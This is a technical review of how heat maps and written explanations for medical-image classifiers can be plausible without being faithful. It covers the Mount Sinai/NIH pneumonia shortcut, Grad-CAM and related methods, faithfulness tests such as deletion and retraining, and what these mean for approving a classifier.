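# Plausible and faithful explanations in the approval of safety-critical classifiers

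## What plausible and faithful explanations are, and where they enter an approval

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input to a category. For example, it may label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or a frame from a car's camera "pedestrian" or "clear road". Modern image classifiers contain millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular X-ray was classified as pneumonia. Developers therefore often supply an explanation with the output. This may be a heat map (also called a saliency map), which marks the regions of the image that supposedly influenced the output, or a written explanation, which is a model-generated rationale in ordinary language. People use these explanations to decide whether to release, authorise or buy a classifier, or to act on its output. But an explanation can convince them without describing what the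 classifier actually did.

### A pneumonia classifier that recognises the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH). Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays.

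With a gap that large, a model can score well without using any information from the lungs. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled collection came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gave an AUC of 0.861. The network trained on both collections reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within NIH, and 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, so much of the 0.931 probably came from telling the hospitals apart.

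The same group then tested this by resampling the data. When both training hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, a network scored about the same on their data (0.739) as on data from Indiana (0.732). When the group set the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score on the training hospitals' data rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The hospital had become a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the condition of interest. The networks are old, but the shortcut comes from the data, and work from 2026 such as *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* still treats hospital identity as a strong confound.

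Zech and colleagues trained another network solely to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays, and its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. It is an inference that the pneumonia networks used the token too. They could have used other cues, since most individual regions of an NIH image were enough to identify its origin. A simplified case that is easier to reason about is a classifier that reports pneumonia partly from the lungs and partly from a corner marker that shows which hospital took the image.

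### Plausibility, faithfulness and correctness

The standard definitions come from research on text classifiers. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". For the hospital-marker classifier, a heat map highlighting an inflamed lung is plausible. Whether it is faithful depends on how much the lung contributed to the output, which can't be determined from the heat map alone.

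They conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in a test of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by looking that an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Experts cannot supply the correct explanation to test against either, because a radiologist's outline of the pneumonia shows where the disease is, and the classifier may have used something else. Radiologists who rate heat maps are measuring plausibility, however careful they are.

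Jacovi and Goldberg extend the rule to studies that measure whether explanations help people perform better. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever a text classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust classifications that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would accurately describe how the classifier works.

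The rule allows people to take part in a faithfulness test, provided nobody asks them to judge how good the explanation is. In one of the faithfulness tests that Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list, people predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. Other tests involve no people and alter the input, for instance by deleting the regions an explanation ranks highest.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. An explanation compresses a very large computation, so it loses information and will misdescribe the model for some inputs. Critics can therefore always find a counterexample, and calling every method unfaithful does not help anyone choose between them. The degree of faithfulness may differ between models, between tasks, and between inputs to a single model. For example, a heat map of the hospital-marker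 classifier might be accurate enough on X-rays from a hospital that uses no marker but badly misleading on the rest.

This seems right, but an approver still faces the harder question of how faithful an explanation must be, and for which patients. Jacovi and Goldberg left the field to work out how to measure faithfulness. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions, and the conclusions vary across tasks and models.

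Neither definition requires an explanation to be true of the patient. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) use the term "explanation correctness" for how far the information in an explanation is clinically and factually right. They had three radiologists score it from 1 to 7, separately from whether the classifier's advice was right. A correct explanation can still be unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that a model can reach the textbook conclusion in a different way, in which case the textbook argument is sound but does not describe how the model reached it.

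Suppose a Mount Sinai patient has pneumonia in the right lower lung, but the classifier's output depended mostly on the marker. A written explanation that mentions an opacity in the right lower lung is correct and plausible but unfaithful. For a Mount Sinai patient with clear lungs, the same explanation is also incorrect, though a hurried reader may still believe it. A heat map centred on the marker is faithful in both cases, but it is implausible and incorrect as a guide to where the disease is.

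Researchers use "plausibility" in different ways. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as agreement with expert labels, which is closer to correctness, and measures it by overlap with the outline of a lesion. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) but do not speak for it. In a validation document, a "plausible" heat map may therefore be one that readers believed or one that matched an outline, and neither is evidence of faithfulness.

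### Four combinations, two appearances

Crossing plausibility with faithfulness gives four cases, shown here for a reviewer who is deciding whether to approve a pneumonia classifier.

| Explanation | What the heat map marks | What drove the output | What the reviewer is likely to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible and faithful | The diseased lung | The diseased lung | Approve, rightly if the accuracy results also hold |
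| Plausible but unfaithful | The diseased lung | The hospital marker | Approve, and the shortcut goes into use |
| Implausible but faithful | The hospital marker | The hospital marker | Stop and investigate, rightly |
| Implausible and unfaithful | The hospital marker | The diseased lung | Delay or reject a sound classifier |

The reviewer can see only the heat map, which looks the same in both lung cases and the same in both marker cases. Distinguishing the cases within each pair requires a test of faithfulness that doesn't rely on the reviewer's visual judgment.

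A faithful explanation of a bad classifier should look wrong, which helps reviewers notice the fault before they approve the classifier. If a method draws a neat patch over the lung whichever feature the classifier used, the patch is no evidence either way. A developer who adopts such a method because radiologists like its pictures removes this warning without fixing the classifier.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's reasoning. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. The reader wants to understand the decision, but a system that pursues plausibility is built to persuade. They argue that when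 the model is wrong, this difference is like that between an innocent mistake and a lie.

The order of testing matters for the same reason. Lago and colleagues propose that an explanation method pass tests of consistency, plausibility and faithfulness, in that order, before clinicians try it out. With the hospital-marker classifier, a faithful heat map would fail the plausibility test before anyone had tested its faithfulness. Lago and colleagues recognize this problem. They describe an explanation that correctly exposes a flawed classifier by highlighting patient information in the background, and they recommend assessing plausibility and faithfulness independently. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with requiring an explanation method to pass the plausibility test first. The sequence makes more sense for a classifier that other evidence has already shown to be sound.

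Readers can misunderstand an explanation even when it is both plausible and faithful. In their follow-up, Jacovi and Goldberg examine text models in which one component highlights words and another predicts from those words alone. For one such model, on film reviews, the pattern of highlighting without the words was enough to guess the model's decision 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. This does not prove that the model used the pattern, but a reader who assumes that the meaning of the words determined the decision could be wrong.

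### Where explanations meet a decision

A sign-off is a decision to release, authorise or buy a classifier, or to act on its output. The hospital-marker classifier would go through four sign-offs before it affected a patient's care.

The developer decides whether to release the classifier. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that the main readers of explanations were engineers, who used them to audit models before deployment. Organisations generally treated domain experts' judgement as the implicit standard, and many saw narrowing the gap between expert intuition and explanation as the key to success. An engineer can narrow that gap by repairing the model, which makes people safer, but can also narrow it without improving safety by choosing an explanation method whose pictures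 better match expert intuition.

By June 2026, the FDA had issued 1,614 authorisations for AI-enabled medical devices, 76% of them in radiology, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Many of these products offer no explanation. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, reviewed 104 image-reading products that the FDA cleared up to October 2023. The most common entry under explanation was "none", largely because 59% of the products only flag urgent cases for earlier reading. The explanations that products did give were mostly locations, marked with a box or a heat map.

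The next step is purchase by a hospital or, for a driving system, by a fleet operator. *To buy or not to buy* (Omoumi, Ducarouge and colleagues, 2021) gives radiology departments a checklist that includes whether the results are interpretable and which visualisation the product uses, such as a heat map. The checklist has no item on evidence that the heat map is faithful. Buyers are also meant to ask whether the disease was more common among patients at one training site than at another. An honest answer would have exposed the risk in the pneumonia data without any explanation of the classifier's output.

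The clinician or driver makes the last decision, which is whether to accept or override a single output. A heat map also describes a single output, so it at least has the same scope as that decision. Developers, regulators and buyers judge the classifier as a whole, so they must also generalise from whatever examples they happened to see.

### Measuring over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting an output that is right. The simplest measure is a share:

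over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs shown

In a hypothetical study, clinicians read 100 X-rays with advice from a classifier that is right on 80 and wrong on 20. They accept or reject the advice on each X-ray, and rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer.

| | Advice alone | Advice with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
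| Agreement with the classifier | 72% | 86% |
| Correct final decisions | 76% | 78% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 70% |

The explanation has raised agreement, which a vendor could present as trust, and has slightly raised accuracy. But it has also raised the share of the classifier's errors that clinicians accept from two in five to seven in ten. The accuracy figure does not show this because correct advice is four times as common as wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice and criticised agreement rates and final accuracy for the same reason. Thirteen of the studies reported over-reliance separately.

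The simple share counts clinicians as over-relying even when they would have made the same mistake without the advice. Most of the studies therefore record one decision before the advice appears and another after it. Suppose the clinicians in the invented study saw 20 X-rays with bad advice. Before seeing the advice, they were wrong on 5, and they stayed wrong on those. They were initially right on the other 15. They kept the right answer on 12 of those 15 (80%) when shown the advice alone, and on 6 (40%) when also shown the explanation. Researchers call this share relative self-reliance, and it isolates the errors that the advice introduced.

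Real explanations can increase or reduce over-reliance. Kayser and colleagues found that written explanations made clinicians more likely to agree with wrong advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports an experiment in which average over-reliance fell to 0% when the explanation made the AI's mistake obvious, but this analysis was exploratory and the researchers wanted to repeat it with more participants. We can learn little about professionals from much of this literature, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay participants or crowd workers.

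## How heat maps are computed and how their faithfulness is tested

Most heat maps are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate program computes them for a classifier that was not designed to produce explanations. That program makes its own approximations, so the heat map reflects both the classifier and the method used to compute it. A reviewer looking at a red patch over a lung needs to know which features of the patch come from the classifier and which come from the method.

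### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, described a method that researchers still use as a standard point of comparison ten years later. They designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern appears. Later layers filter these maps again, and the maps usually shrink along the way. In the two networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used, the last feature maps are only 14 cells by 14. The final layers turn these last maps into a score for each category.

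To explain the score for a category *c*, Grad-CAM starts from the gradient at every cell of the last feature maps, which is the amount the score would rise per small increase in that cell. It averages the gradients over each feature map to get one weight per map. Then it multiplies every map by its weight, adds the results together and replaces negative values with zero:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

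Here $y^c$ is the score, $A^k$ is the *k*-th feature map, $Z$ is the number of cells in it, and ReLU sets negative values to zero.

Suppose the hospital-marker classifier had only two feature maps of four cells each. The marker is in the top right of the X-ray and a patch of inflamed lung is in the bottom right. Filter 1 responds to anything bright and dense, so it responds to both. Filter 2 responds to clear lung, which counts against pneumonia. The later layers use filter 1's map only at the marker's position.

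| | Top left | Top right (marker) | Bottom left | Bottom right (inflamed lung) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradients for map 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature map 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Gradients for map 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Weighted sum | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

The weight of each map is the average of its gradients, which is 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.2 for map 1 and −0.1 for map 2. The weighted sum is 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 × 0 = 0.8 in the bottom right cell and 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 × 0 = 0.4 in the marker's cell. The heat map is therefore twice as strong over the lung as over the marker.

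That is badly wrong. If the score is linear in these cells, blanking the marker's cell lowers it by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and blanking the inflamed lung changes nothing. Averaging the gradients discarded where the influence was, so the heat map followed the activations, which happened to be strongest over the disease. HiResCAM, a later variant, skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which here gives 1.6 at the marker and zero elsewhere. The error can't arise in networks that simply average each feature map before the final score, because every cell of a map then has the same gradient.

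In the last step, software stretches the small grid to the size of the image for display, usually by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. A pixel halfway between the marker's cell and the lung's cell would get 0.6, although the method never computed a value for that spot. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, one cell of a 14-by-14 grid covers 2.5 cm, and a single active cell spreads into a soft-edged patch about 5 cm across. Such a patch fits inside a lung and has the hazy outline of an infection, but the haze comes from the interpolation and would look the same if the classifier had used one sharp rib edge somewhere in the cell.

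Grad-CAM can still lead researchers to a real shortcut. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 search-engine images of each, and its maps concentrated on faces and hairstyles. In those images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When the team raised the share of female doctors and male nurses in the training set without enlarging it, accuracy on new images rose from 82% to 90%.

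The Grad-CAM paper reports weaker results from a direct test of faithfulness. The researchers covered patches of 2,510 photographs, recorded how much the classifier's score changed, and compared those changes with the heat maps. The average rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. Three rival methods scored between 0.168 and 0.220, so Grad-CAM's correlation was the highest of the four, though all were weak.

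In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network was more than 99.99% confident that it showed an airliner. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog, although the network now gave "boxer" a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. They took this as evidence of robustness, but a reviewer could take it as a warning, because it shows that a map can neatly highlight the right object even when the network has almost ruled that object out.

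### Integrated gradients and attention rollout

A plain gradient can miss a feature that matters. Take a score that rises with a pixel's value until the value reaches 1 and then stays flat. At a value of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the pixel has raised the score from 0 to 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, to the real image $x$:

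$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the pixel gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full rise in the score. In general the values for all pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness. Their method is also linear, which means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its heat map is the same weighted sum of their heat maps.

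The choice of baseline limits which pixels the heat map can highlight. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for any pixel that equals the baseline, so with a black baseline, black pixels always get a score of zero. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so a classifier that detects a collapsed lung by the air around it could depend heavily on pixels that integrated gradients must mark as nearly irrelevant.

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches. In each layer, a transformer recomputes the representation of each patch as a mixture of all the patches, and the mixing proportions are its attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace these mixtures back to the input. For each layer they average the weights over the layer's parallel attention units, then mix the result half and half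 with the identity matrix, because every layer also adds its input to its output:

$$A = 0.5\,W_{\text{att}} + 0.5\,I$$

Multiplying the attention matrices across all layers adds up every route from a patch to the output, with each route weighted by the product of the attention along it.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. On a small transformer that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, rollout from the last layer had a correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for raw attention weights. On a larger sentiment classifier, rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13, barely above the 0.09 for raw attention. They warned that the method makes many simplifying assumptions. For example, it leaves out everything that happens to a patch's content between one mixing step and the next. *Interior interpretability with attention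 rollout* (2026) accordingly treats "influence" in a rollout map as a property of the rollout calculation, not an exact record of the network's internal states. Rollout also doesn't take into account which category is being explained, so a scan gets the same map whether the question is why the classifier chose "malignant" or why it didn't choose "benign".

### Randomising the weights

Nobody knows the correct heat map for a large network, so tests of faithfulness have to work without one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and observed how the heat maps changed. Because the random network has learned nothing, a heat map that looks similar for both networks cannot be describing what the trained network learned.

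The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should, when the team randomised the network's layers. Those from guided backpropagation, and from a hybrid of it and Grad-CAM, hardly changed even after the team had randomised every layer. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, and it gives crisp, attractive pictures. Integrated gradients fell in between. Randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for or against the category, but the outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible, so someone judging by eye could have missed the change.

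A companion test retrains the network on shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise its training images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed methods to an edge detector, which finds sharp transitions in an image without using a classifier. Its output can look much like an explanation because people expect the evidence to lie along an object's edges.

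The test assumes that a trained and an untrained network should produce different maps. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that this depends on the task. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a faithful map for the trained network highlights the digit, and so does the map for a random network that responds to strokes. The two maps then match even if the method is faithful. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks that avoid this problem. In one, each image paired a picture from one group, such as an espresso, with a picture from another, such as a baboon, and only the first picture determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one.

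Their evidence consists of example maps from small artificial tasks, so it doesn't justify using guided backpropagation in hospitals, but it does make the test a weaker way to rank methods. Chest X-rays are more like the digits than like the espresso pairs, since they all show the same organs in the same places. Passing the test also proves little. In the worked example above, randomising the weights would almost certainly change the Grad-CAM map, but the trained network's map would still be wrong about the marker.

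### Deletion and insertion curves

A stricter test measures whether the highlighted pixels matter to the output. Most later work uses the form that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave it in *RISE*. In the deletion test, a program removes pixels from highest-ranked to lowest and plots the classifier's confidence against the fraction removed. If the heat map ranks the pixels well, confidence falls sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good ranking gives a large area.

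A program that removes a pixel from an image has to put something in its place. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval region added to a plain canvas could lead a classifier to report a balloon, so they started insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings and its confidence hardly drops. This reason is slightly troubling because the fill that lowers confidence fastest may do so by creating a strange image.

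For the hospital-marker classifier, the choice of fill could decide the result. Covering a metal marker at the dark edge of an X-ray with a black square leaves an ordinary-looking X-ray, but the same square over the heart creates an object that no training image contained. The classifier's confidence may then fall because of the square rather than because the heart is hidden, so a heat map that wrongly highlighted the heart could score higher than one that correctly highlighted the marker.

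Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised this objection in 2017. They reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate artefacts of the altered images, faults in the model and faults in the heat-map method. They therefore derived a method from axioms instead.

The shape of a heat map also affects its score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion gives better scores to maps that pick out small regions sharply, while insertion gives better scores to more spread-out maps, which add secondary evidence sooner. The paper argues that deletion is preferable because it starts from the real image, so at least the early part of the curve is based on images close to those the classifier was trained on.

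### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the accuracy lost when pixels are removed is due to the altered images being unlike the training images. Their network classified everyday photographs with 76.68% accuracy, which fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in this way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

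The ROAR benchmark ("remove and retrain") replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trains new networks on the altered images and measures their accuracy. A good ranking should lower accuracy more than a random one, because it removes information that the new networks cannot recover. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking on three collections of photographs, and often did worse, although all three had appeared to work in the test without retraining. Two other methods, which take the mean square or the variance of the gradients over many noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

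But because ROAR retrains, it measures the accuracy of a different network from the one the heat map described. Suppose a heat map correctly identifies the hospital marker, and ROAR erases the marker from every X-ray. The new network could still recognise the hospital from other parts of the image, so accuracy would hold up and a perfectly faithful heat map would get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy problem and test several levels of removal, hoping that accuracy will drop sharply once the last redundant cue is gone. When cues are spread over the whole image, that may not happen until very little of the image is left.

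*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a method always cuts out the shape of the object, the network may be able to infer the class from the shape of the hole.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found a different bias, which favors smooth heat maps over speckled ones. They blurred heat maps with a standard filter that had no access to the classifier or the image, so the blurring could not add information about the classifier. It still improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a variant designed to remove such distortions. A second kind of smoothing did nearly as well.

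They also give a two-pixel example that shows how a map can improve its score by losing information. Each pixel is black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first pixel. A heat map correctly shows which pixel the model treats as important. For half the models that is the second pixel, so the first pixel still gives the label after the deletion, and the map scores badly. A fixed rule that always ranks the first pixel highest contains no information about any model, yet it gets a perfect score because deleting that pixel always removes the label.

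In real photographs, the advantage comes from removing solid blocks. Song and colleagues deleted 90% of each image in a bird collection at random, without using any information from a classifier. Retrained networks reached 62% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered, but only 5% when they formed a single rectangle. The two methods that performed best in the original ROAR experiments tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, so the shape of the removed regions may explain part of the two methods' success.

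Grad-CAM's maps are already blurry. When Song and colleagues blurred them further, the results were inconclusive, which they attributed to the maps' low resolution. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM scored slightly better than a finer-grained method after retraining, but about the same once the researchers smoothed the finer-grained maps. So the interpolation that makes Grad-CAM's maps look anatomical can probably also raise its score in a retraining test.

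### Results on medical images before 2026

Most of the work above used photographs of birds, food and household objects. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied several of the tests to chest X-rays. They tested eight heat-map methods on two public collections, one labelled for collapsed lung and one for pneumonia. They compared the maps with radiologists' outlines, randomised the classifiers' weights, and checked whether the maps stayed the same when they retrained a classifier or changed its architecture.

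All eight methods failed at least one criterion. Five failed the randomisation test on the collapsed-lung data, but only two did on the pneumonia data. Because the methods were the same, this difference supports Yona and Greenfeld's view that the result depends partly on the task. For most methods, the maps also varied more between training runs than the outputs of networks built to locate disease. This is a practical problem for a hospital whose vendor retrains its product, but it doesn't prove that the maps are unfaithful, because two networks trained on the same X-rays may use different features, in which case faithful maps should differ.

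Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, widened the comparison to 16 methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Their classifier graded brain tumours from four types of MRI scan and was right about 88% of the time. A radiologist reads the four types differently, so a heat map could usefully show which type the classifier relied on. Jin and colleagues blanked whole scan types in every combination to calculate each type's average contribution to accuracy, then checked whether the heat maps ranked the four types in the same order. They concluded that none of the 16 methods met the clinical requirement to reflect the model's decision process correctly.

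Jin and colleagues blanked the scans by filling them with zeros, without retraining the classifier, so some of each scan type's measured contribution may come from how the classifier handles blank scans it wasn't trained on. Their method tests whether a map ranks the four scan types correctly, which a buyer might want to know, but it can't test whether the map picked the right place within a scan. They also reviewed 102 papers that proposed or applied explanation methods in medical imaging, and found that only 5% had evaluated them with both computational measures and physicians.

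### The 2026 breast MRI study

In September 2026, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen published *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a study of how much the removal method matters. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts from a public European collection, each labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a vision transformer on 792 of the scans and kept 116 for the test. The classifier was mediocre, with 57% accuracy over the three categories. It did best at separating malignant scans from the rest (AUC 0.81), but it detected only 53% of the malignant scans.

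The team compared seven heat-map methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only attention weights. Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR combine attention weights with gradients for a chosen diagnosis. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM treat the transformer's patches as the cells of a feature map. The team added a random ranking of the patches as a control.

The deletion test removed patches in steps of 5% of the image, using four methods. Black masking filled each patch with a value 10 standard deviations below the average brightness, and white masking with a value 10 standard deviations above it. Both values lie outside the range of any test scan. Minimum-intensity masking used the darkest value in the same scan. Attention masking blocked the patch inside the transformer's attention calculation instead of replacing it, so the network computed its output from the remaining patches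 only.

The comparison of all four covers the methods that produce a separate map for each diagnosis. Lower scores are better.

| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
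| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM's measured faithfulness depended on the masking method, even though both tests used the same heat maps and classifier. With black masking, Grad-CAM looked little better than a random ranking. It beat that ranking by 0.008, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. With attention masking, the gap was 0.176 and the intervals were far apart.

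The table shows that the difference comes mainly from the random ranking, whose score goes from 0.355 to 0.512, while Grad-CAM's stays between 0.323 and 0.347. If one patch in a hundred contains the tumour, deleting patches at random with attention masking removes it about halfway through on average, and the classifier can remain confident until then. With black masking, the first few squares are so unlike anything in the training data that they can wreck the output while the tumour is still visible. The order of deletion then makes little difference, so all rankings score about the same.

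The size of the black-masking scores fits this explanation. The study averages its scores over the three diagnoses, whose probabilities add up to 1, so a classifier that gave the same probabilities for every damaged scan would score one third. All the black-masking scores are just above that, between 0.346 and 0.358. The published numbers suggest, though they don't prove, that the curves mostly reflect a classifier that had stopped responding to the scans.

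Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed. For the methods in the table that seems somewhat overstated. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout take the first two places under every removal method, separated by at most 0.010, and only the order below them moves around. What depends strongly on the removal method is whether any heat map appears to be better than chance. (The study also prints a second score for GMAR under attention masking, 0.445 instead of 0.412, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. It makes no difference to the top two.)

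They considered attention masking the most principled of the four methods and used it for the remaining tests. On the first 30% of deletions, where lower is better, gradient attention rollout scored 0.110, Grad-CAM 0.117 and a random baseline 0.173. On insertion, where higher is better, Grad-CAM led with 0.637, against 0.621 for gradient attention rollout and 0.505 for the random baseline. The argument for attention masking is good, because the method introduces no artificial object into the scan. However, it still assumes that the classifier can cope with an incomplete scan. It also works only for transformers, so a developer with a convolutional network has to choose a fill for the deleted regions.

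HiResCAM's designers meant it to be more faithful than Grad-CAM, and in the earlier four-cell example it was. But on these scans it did clearly worse, at 0.417 against Grad-CAM's 0.336. The argument for HiResCAM was sound, but it concerned only one mechanism and didn't predict how the methods would compare on a real classifier.

Attention rollout and last-layer attention scored 0.413 and 0.407 for deletion under attention masking, much worse than Grad-CAM. But the test measures confidence in one diagnosis, and those two methods produce one map for all diagnoses. To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses, ignoring the sign of the gradients. Grad-CAM's score worsened to 0.475, behind both attention methods. Much of its original lead therefore came from using a map specific to the diagnosis being tested.

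In an approval file, the statement that "the heat maps passed a deletion test" is almost meaningless unless the file also reports what replaced the deleted patches, what a random ranking scored, and which diagnosis the maps and the test referred to. Even a complete report gives an average, which can hide misleading maps for a minority of patients.

### An impossibility theorem

Better tests would help people choose between methods, but some methods have a limit that testing can't remove. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this limit exists for heat-map methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method.

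The theorem concerns someone who sees only the heat map and wants to know how the model behaves near the input, for example whether its score would fall if a certain region became slightly darker. It assumes that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet. No rule for inferring the answer from the heat map is then guaranteed to beat random guessing. In the worst case, any such rule returns "yes" at least as often when the true answer is "no" as when it is "yes".

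One pixel is enough to see why. Let its brightness *t* run from 0 (the black baseline) to 1 (its value in the X-ray), and compare two models:

- Model A has the score 0.8*t*.
- Model B has the score 0.8*t* + 2*t*(1 − *t*).

Both models score 0 at the baseline and 0.8 on the X-ray, so by completeness, integrated gradients gives the pixel 0.8 in both cases. Dimming the pixel to 0.7 lowers model A's score to 0.56 but raises model B's to 0.98, even though their heat maps are identical. The same construction works with a million pixels. Adding to the score any function of one pixel that is zero at both the baseline and the pixel's actual value leaves the integrated gradients map unchanged, but it can make the model respond to small changes in almost any way.

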